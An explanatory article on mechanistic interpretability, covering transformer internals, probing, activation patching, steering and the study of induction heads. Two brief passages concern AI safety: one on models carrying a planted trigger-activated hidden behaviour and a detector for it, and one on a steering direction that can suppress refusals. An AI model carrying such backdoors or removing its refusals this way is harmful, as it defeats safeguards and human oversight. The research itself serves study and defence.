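# Interpretability: How Language Models Draw Meaning from Prompts and Express It

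## How a language model turns a prompt into the next word, and what training specifies

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce answers by repeating this step, adding one piece at a time. The network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable values called parameters or weights. In the branch of AI research called interpretability, researchers try to work out what such a network has learned and why it answers as it does. In mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed form of this research, they examine and alter the network's internal states while it processes a text.

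This research is needed even though people built these systems. Anyone who has a model's files can read every parameter and record every intermediate number, and the developers wrote the rule that set the parameters. But they didn't write the procedure that the trained network follows when it answers a question. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares this to gardening, since a gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

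### From prompt to next word

To process the prompt "The sky is", software first splits it into three tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts from the vectors for "The", "sky" and "is". Most models also include information about the order of the tokens.

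Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer, a block of neurons that works on one token position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. If h is the vector at some position, one layer does this:

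h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the vector at each position is therefore the original embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP layer has added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but a component in layer 3 can write something there that a component in layer 40 reads. What a component writes stays in the sum unless a later one adds its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different components can use different parts of the space without interfering. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that comes before each part reads the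 stream.)

At the position of "is", the starting vector contains nothing about the sky. Attention has to bring that information in, because it is the only operation that moves information between positions. In these models, it can only draw on the current and earlier positions. Once an attention head has copied something about "sky" into the vector at "is", the MLP layer there can act on the combination. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector in proportion to the result. For example, a neuron might respond to "sky, with a description to follow" and add a vector favouring "blue", though most real neurons respond to several unrelated things.

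The model then multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose only three tokens had scores high enough to matter, "blue" with 6, "clear" with 5 and "dark" with 3. Their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The software picks a token, often by drawing at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

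The last vector is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this decomposition, which researchers can use to measure how much a given head added directly to the score of "blue". It leaves out the head's indirect effect through later components that used its output.

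Elhage and colleagues also analyzed a transformer with no layers. Such a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it can reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer needs layers to do anything beyond this, and the attention in those layers is what lets it use earlier words.

### One attention step in numbers

A head computes

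softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V each hold one row per token. The head makes these rows by multiplying each residual stream vector by three learned matrices. The first gives a query, which stands for what this position is looking for. The second gives a key, which stands for what a position offers to others that are looking. The third gives a value, the material that a position hands over if another attends to it. The number d is the length of a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.

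Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let the query at "is" be (2, 0, 1, 0). All the numbers here are invented.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| sky | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 4, 0, 0) |
| is | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives about (0.09, 2.66, 0.49, 0). Most of this result comes from "sky". A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, converts the four numbers into a vector as long as the residual stream, and the head adds that vector to the stream at "is".

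In this calculation, the query and key matrices determined the attention weights (0.09, 0.67 and 0.24), while the value and output matrices determined what the head copied from each position. If we replaced the value at "sky" with (0, 0, 0, 4), the weights would stay the same but the head's output would change. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they showed that we can analyse them separately. The QK circuit is much easier to inspect. As *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, whereas the numbers in a value vector need not correspond to anything with a name.

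Plots of attention patterns can mislead for the same reason. If the value at "sky" were (0, 0, 0, 0), the head would still put two thirds of its weight there but move nothing from that position. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training starts from random parameters. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss at that point is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. If the text continues "The sky is blue", the loss in the example is −log 0.71, or 0.35. If it continues "The sky is clear", the loss is 1.35. The average over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss:

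L(θ) = average of −log p_θ(next token | tokens before it)

Here θ stands for all the parameters. Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. At each step, it computes how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves that parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus one if that token came next. If "clear" came next, the slopes are −0.74 for "clear", 0.71 for "blue" and 0.04 for "dark", so the step raises the score of "clear" and lowers the other two. Carrying the same calculation backwards through every layer gives the slopes the optimiser uses to adjust each matrix that contributed. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the usual picture of training as a walk downhill through a landscape, where each point is a setting of the parameters and its height is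 the loss.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from people, a model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

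All of these rules apply to outputs. Pretraining sets a definite target for them, since the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies with which tokens follow each context. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) wrote out this condition for models that fill in a missing word. The minimum loss is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. But the loss depends on the parameters only through the probabilities, so two networks that assign the same probabilities to the training text have the same loss, however they compute them.

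Some of this freedom is harmless. If we rotate the whole residual stream and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model gives exactly the same output for every prompt. Infinitely many parameter settings therefore implement the same procedure. So individual coordinates of the stream have no special significance, which is one reason researchers look for directions in it.

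Training can produce networks that agree on the training data but differ on other inputs, and these are the differences that matter for behaviour. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives a very clean example. The researchers trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different numbers. Only the random starting weights differed between runs; the architecture, the data and the order of the data stayed the same. Every network in the comparison sorted perfectly and reached nearly zero loss. The researchers then switched off the second attention layer. Some networks sorted as well as before, because they had learned to sort with one attention step. The others had learned to use two steps, and they now sorted almost no lists correctly.

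At the training length, the answers of the one-step and two-step networks were indistinguishable. On longer lists, the two-step networks still sorted almost perfectly, while the one-step networks failed. Gatmiry and colleagues traced much of the difference to numbers that lie close together. In a list of 16 drawn from a wide range, neighbours in the sorted order usually have gaps between them, so a network can score very well without handling small gaps reliably. In longer lists, the numbers are closer together. The one-step networks could not sort a run of consecutive integers even in a short list, a weakness that random test lists had rarely exposed.

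Which kind of network training produced depended on the initial scale of the weights, which isn't part of the task. In one setting, 26 of 100 random starts gave two-step networks. Raising the initial scale of the second layer's weights from 0.01 to 0.013 increased that to all 100, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced it to none. A general preference for simple solutions would not have predicted which kind was better either, since the one-step networks handled long inputs better on a related task, finding the smallest number in a list.

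Liu and colleagues had found something similar using artificial text simple enough to calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models kept improving at downstream tasks after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones at practically the same loss. The optimiser evidently tends to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Liu and colleagues proved that one standard form of gradient descent tends towards flat regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss.

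Sorting networks and artificial text are very different from a commercial assistant, and there is evidence that scale narrows the range of training outcomes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in their random seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions converged again after a period of divergence, but the smaller models' predictions never did. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which internal representations were largely the same across seeds. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on natural data learn different procedures, as their sorters did. Converging predictions would not settle the question, because the two kinds of sorter also agreed in their predictions on every length they had trained on. Even if every large model did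 learn the same procedure, researchers could not identify it from the training rule and would have to examine the model's internals.

### Reading internal states

The numbers a network computes at some internal point for a given input are its activations there. Some methods only read them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To test whether the residual stream at "is" records what the sentence is about, a researcher would run many sentences through the model, save the vector at that position, label each vector with its sentence's subject, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. However, later layers may not use that information, and the probe may be relying on something that is only correlated with the label.

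A powerful enough probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may account for its success. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. These problems matter little for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. Such a detector may be good enough as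 an alarm, even though it does not explain how the behaviour comes about.

The logit lens, which needs no labels, multiplies the residual stream after an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. The result is a ranking of possible next tokens. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) connects this method with the view that a transformer refines a guess layer by layer. For "The sky is", the token "blue" might rank low in the early layers and near the top in later ones.

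The method relies on middle layers storing information in the format the output matrix decodes. They often don't, so a meaningless list of tokens may reflect only a mismatch of format. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. But researchers train that correction to match the model's final answer, so it can skip the intermediate steps they hoped to see. Like a probe, the lens shows what researchers can recover from a state, which may differ from what the rest of the network uses.

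### Changing internal states

Researchers interfere with a state to learn what it does. The crudest method is ablation, in which they set a component's output, or one direction within it, to zero or to its average value. If the model then fails, the component was necessary for that behaviour on those prompts. The second attention layer in the sorting networks was an unusually clear case, because accuracy either did not change or collapsed.

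Large models seldom give such clear results. Several components may perform the same function, so that removing one changes little. Quanta Magazine describes cases of self-repair, in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. A component may therefore have contributed to the output even if ablating it has no effect. A large effect can also mislead, because later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal use, and the damage may come from that unusual input.

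Activation patching replaces the missing state with a real one from another run. Researchers run the model on "The sky is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The grass is", copy one saved activation into the matching place, and let the run finish. They measure how much the output changes, usually using the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Suppose "blue" minus "green" is +4 in the sky run and −3 in the grass run, and copying one head's output raises the grass run's value to +2. Copying that output has closed five sevenths of the gap between the two runs.

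Copying an activation from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries information about "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron depends on both words. Replacing either one's activation with that from the altered run breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who ran only the first kind of test would miss the head.

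A component's effect may also depend on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that an ordinary patching score combines this dependence with the component's own effect. As a result, in a much-studied circuit of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, some components looked more important than they were and others did not show up at all. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much patching can miss. Suppose the answer is a polynomial of degree three or less in the outputs of two components, and the second component's output depends linearly on the first's. The polynomial has ten free coefficients, but patching the components one at a time can determine only seven of the ten independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five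 components, 40 of 56 combinations, or 71%, are undetermined.

Those figures describe an idealised case, and the problem may be mild in practice. Kadu and colleagues also changed two connected heads of the GPT-2 circuit together. In the median run, altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size. They call the result exploratory, but it suggests that an effect measured alone can carry over when other parts change, as many published circuits assume.

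Patching can also create artificial states, because a vector from one run is inserted among activations from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several others. Makelov and colleagues found that patching part of a vector can succeed through a parallel route that is normally dormant, though others dispute how common this is. Sutter and colleagues proved that any network will appear to implement any algorithm if a researcher may use a sufficiently flexible mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's steps. A successful match is therefore stronger evidence when the mapping is simpler.

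In steering, researchers add a chosen vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. They often compute v by averaging the activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with requests that a model refused and requests that it granted, and the resulting direction could strongly raise or suppress refusal. A steering effect shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but it does not establish that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, since a large added vector may disturb several things at once. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction found with one set of prompts may not work on another.

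No single test is enough to support an explanation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler stand-in preserves it, and all of this holds on examples that weren't used to find the circuit. Even then, the explanation is usually partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

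### When a state means something to the model

An internal state carries content for a model if it varies with something in the text, and if changing the state changes the answer accordingly. This is a more modest claim than saying that a model "understands" a prompt or "has a concept" of the sky, which is hard to test. Barez and colleagues define a feature in nearly the same way, as a structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences it.

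"Accordingly" here means that the answer changes to match the new state. If a researcher replaces the state that stands for the sky with the state that stands for grass, the answer should change from "blue" to "green". If it turns into nonsense, the swap has shown only that the model needed something in that place. A probe or a lens can support the first half of the definition, and patching or steering can support the second. For example, a researcher might be able to read the number of commas in a prompt from the model's activations, even though changing that information never affects an answer. The comma count would then carry no content for the model.

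Content in this sense is relative to the prompts someone has tried. A state might track the subject of a sentence in short statements and do something different in a poem. The content also need not match any human word, because a network may sort its inputs by distinctions that people have never named. The definition leaves open the philosophical question of whether a system trained only on text can refer to the sky itself.

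## Continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt

Given the sequence A B C A B, a trained language model will usually predict C, even if the letters stand for random tokens that never appeared together in its training data. The same ability helps with ordinary text, such as the name "Dursley" in *Harry Potter*, which consists of several tokens. After the name has appeared once in a passage, a model can complete it from its first token. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to a kind of attention head they named the induction head. Researchers understand the mechanism unusually well, but they disagree about how much it explains of the way models use their prompts.

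### How two heads find the next token

The circuit has two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and adds a vector to the residual stream that identifies the previous token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

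The later head is the induction head. At position 5, it forms a query from the current token, B, and compares it with keys formed from the vectors that the earlier head added. Only position 3 carries "after B", so that position receives most of the attention. The induction head then copies the token there, C, by adding a vector at position 5 that raises the logit of C.

In symbols, let e(B) be the embedding of B, and let P be the product of the previous-token head's value and output matrices. If we leave out position information, the residual stream at position 3 is e(C) + P e(B). The induction head's attention score from position 5 to position 3 is then roughly

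score = W_Q e(B) · W_K [e(C) + P e(B)]

where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. The important part is W_Q e(B) · W_K P e(B). In a trained model, this kind of term is large when the token in the query is the same as the token in the key, whichever token that is, and small when they differ.

A single layer isn't enough, because without the term P e(B) the attention score would depend only on B, C and their positions. A one-layer model can learn from its training text that C often follows B, but its attention score can't reflect that B came just before C in this prompt. With random tokens, there is no other basis for predicting C. More elaborate mechanisms also match on information that an earlier head has left at a position, such as the lookback that helps models keep track of who goes with what.

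In practice the circuit can have more parts than two heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied a 127-million-parameter model in *What Survives the Reset*. Its previous-token head has to attend by position whatever the tokens are, so it needs a component of the residual stream that is the same everywhere. The first MLP layer supplies that component. When they set that layer's output to zero, the head's average attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average, which carries no information about particular tokens, the head's average attention to the preceding token was 1.00.

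They also wrote the circuit by hand into an otherwise random network, using a few statistics measured on a trained model but none of its weights, and then trained the network on 30 million words of English. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) reached 70.5, against 88.4 for a network that started from fully random weights. A network that started with all the internal layers of a model trained on 100 million words reached 70.9, so the hand-built circuit alone gave as large an advantage as those layers did. This is unusually good evidence that researchers understand a mechanism. The advantage shrank with longer training, as the fully random network formed its own induction heads.

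### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice in a row, because tracing a circuit through the weights is hard in large models. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

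If the random sequence has n tokens, a head at position i in the second copy should attend to position i − n + 1. In A B C A B C, for example, n is 3, so the head at position 5 should attend to position 3. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight α that a head puts on the correct position:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summing over i from n + 1 to 2n

A score of 1 would mean that the head always put all its attention on the right token. In Fittschen and colleagues' version of the test, chance was about 0.008, and they counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. The test uses random tokens so that a head can't score well just by attending to plausible continuations.

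Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, which shows how much the extra context helps. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.

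Some predictions got worse when induction heads formed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows the first two instances of "Mrs". When "Mrs Potter" then appears for the first time, the model wrongly predicts "Dursley" again, and its loss on "Potter" is higher than it was before the heads formed.

Models with only one layer never went through the transition, as the account of the circuit predicts. Olsson and colleagues tested this further by changing the architecture, so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

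k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own value of s, a number between 0 and 1 that is set during training. The key at C now contains information about B without relying on an earlier layer. With this one change, one-layer models acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

They also removed individual heads, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all of the in-context learning they measured came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, and they described the evidence there as correlational. Another possibility they considered is that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

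### Copying and learning from examples

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". That answer isn't in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens can't supply it directly. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also match tokens that are similar rather than identical. They showed a few heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also took part in translation or more abstract pattern matching.

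Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two earlier groups had described. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. To find the heads that carry one, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers among the examples in prompts for the same task, so that the examples no longer demonstrate it, and replace one head's output with that head's average. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head gets a high function-vector score.

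Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most of the models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too, which earlier ablation studies had not accounted for.

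To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

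The result reversed under the 2022 measure, the difference between losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Long texts repeat names and phrases, and induction heads help predict the repeats. Much of the apparent contradiction thus comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

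Induction heads also matter in tasks where the prompt contains the sequences to continue. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task.

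Induction heads may also be an early stage of function-vector heads. In Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but the researchers found no induction heads that had previously scored high as function-vector heads. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this idea because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows whether a head is necessary for an ability at that checkpoint, not whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

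Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the context. That model still received repeated phrases as input but was not directly trained to complete them. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss. They named the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

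| Measurement | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that reach a prefix-matching score above 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that call for new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The method strongly suppressed copying, but the model could still learn tasks from examples. The last row suggests that some of the ordinary model's accuracy came from repeating answers in the examples. Şahin and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of tokens left out at random. At step 5,000, it repeated sequences about as well as the ordinary model, so having fewer training targets did not cause the loss of copying. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX and still mattered for these tasks.

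This counts against the idea that induction heads must appear abruptly before a model can learn from examples, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from examples without induction heads. By the end of training, HAPAX had cut accuracy at random repetition by 66% relative to the ordinary model, so a good deal of copying remained. Both models also had low accuracy on many of the tasks, averaging 4 to 6% on translation. The main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, though a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

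Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. When they changed the training data to speed up or delay induction heads, in-context learning changed too, and they took this as causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. But they measured in-context learning by comparing losses early and late in a text. By that kind of measure, the HAPAX model appeared to get worse during training even as it learned to do tasks from examples. Their result therefore supports a causal link between induction heads and the gain from longer context, but provides little evidence about learning a new task from examples.

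Some heads continue patterns without matching tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule such as ABA or ABB, each made from different random tokens, and an unfinished third example. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time. Ordinary induction can't do this because no token recurs from one example to the next. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads involved. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role in the example, "symbolic induction heads" in middle layers predict the next role, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that has that role in the current example. The symbolic induction heads were distinct from the standard induction heads, although they continue patterns of roles in the same way that standard induction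 heads continue patterns of tokens.

### Attention weights as explanations

An attention map shows which positions a model weights most. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that such a map shouldn't be read as an explanation of the model's prediction. They trained recurrent networks, an older architecture, with an attention layer on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They found only a weak link between attention weights and a word's importance, and for many inputs they could construct very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction.

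Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. A network learns its attention together with everything else, so they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. This was harder on some datasets than on others. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler network, the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones. On some datasets, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention had little to explain there. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed, or only plausible. Finding a second set of weights that gives the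 same answer doesn't show that the first set played no part in producing it.

Researchers can measure where an induction head attends, what it copies and whether the copy matters. Heads often score high on one measure and low on another. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that helps translate between English, French and German, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They suspect that later layers have to process its output further. Under HAPAX, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores attended to the right token but made it less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

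A head may also attend and copy correctly without affecting the behaviour being studied. The induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed from the larger models contributed little to learning from examples, but did help with prediction later in a text.

Even when a head passes all of these tests, its attention map doesn't show why it attends to a token. In A B C A B, the map shows a large weight from the last B to C. The head attends to C because the token before C matches the last B, and this match depends on a vector that another head wrote in an earlier layer. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the head responds to C itself. The evidence for the match comes from the altered one-layer models and the previous-token head, neither of which is visible in the map.

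Claims about what a head does can fail in another way. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested heads that support arithmetic, comparisons, and calculations with digits, dates and times in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study doesn't cover the induction heads above, but it applies to any argument that infers a head's function from an ablation. Removing five heads from Qwen damaged its answers about clock times. Restoring the most important of these heads at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, and a probe could read information about the task from its activations. By the usual standards, these results might suggest that the head carries the requested operation.

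Quirke then moved the head's activation from a prompt that asked for addition into a matched prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.209. However, it rose by 1.338 in a control transfer between prompts that asked for the same operation, so the activation carried something broad about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task and found no head that transferred cleanly. The same method recovered function vectors when Quirke inserted them into a prompt that left the task open. But it may be insensitive to operations that a prompt already specifies, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that no such state exists.

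### What training statistics predict

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but that range is specific to their training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the setup and recorded when the best prefix-matching score in each model began to rise. If B is the number of sequences in each update and C the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of updates before that point is

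U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Suppose B is 16 and C is 1,024. Then e^13.26 is about 574,000, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size would require 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Pythia was trained with much larger batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. The formula estimates when the rise starts, which may be why Yin and Steinhardt place the heads somewhat later.

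The formula doesn't include model size because it made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at r = .986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues trained only the models with up to 350 million parameters and used existing Pythia checkpoints for the larger ones. The number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A correlation can be very high over such a wide range even if individual predictions are off by a fair amount.

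They also investigated which texts produce induction heads at all. They trained 60 small models on artificial text and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the token that followed the earlier occurrence then follows again. Induction heads formed above a boundary at roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The same token has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Repetition alone was not enough. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, and no head reached a high prefix-matching score even when the share of repeats and the rate at which the same token followed were both 0.9.

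Real training data contains plenty of repetition. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly individual training samples pushed a head towards its function, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples included LaTeX, XML and strings of repeated gibberish. Removing these samples, which made up at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

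The influential samples were spread evenly through training. Samples from earlier or later worked as well as those from the moment when the scores jumped, and the scores kept rising even when Chen and colleagues left out 95% of the samples at that stage. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs until the circuit starts to work. Scores can jump after gradual preparation, as also happens in grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

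Knowing when induction heads will form doesn't tell researchers which heads will become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained a network three times from the same random internal layers, changing the embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Induction heads formed in 12 different places, none shared by all three runs. Starting weights may still give some heads a slight advantage. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained early layer into an untrained network, a few heads in later layers showed weak prefix matching, and these heads ranked among the strongest in the trained model. The training method also matters. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers built a 3-billion-parameter model by repeatedly duplicating the layers of a smaller one. The larger model's twelve strongest induction heads descended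 from only four heads in the original four-layer model.

More importantly, the formula predicts *when* a known procedure will appear, but it could not have revealed the procedure. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the constant 13.26 to the times at which prefix-matching scores rose, and that score is defined by where an induction head should attend. If nobody had known about induction heads, researchers would have had no such curve to fit. They would have seen only a bump in the loss and a sudden gain from longer context, which several different mechanisms could have produced.

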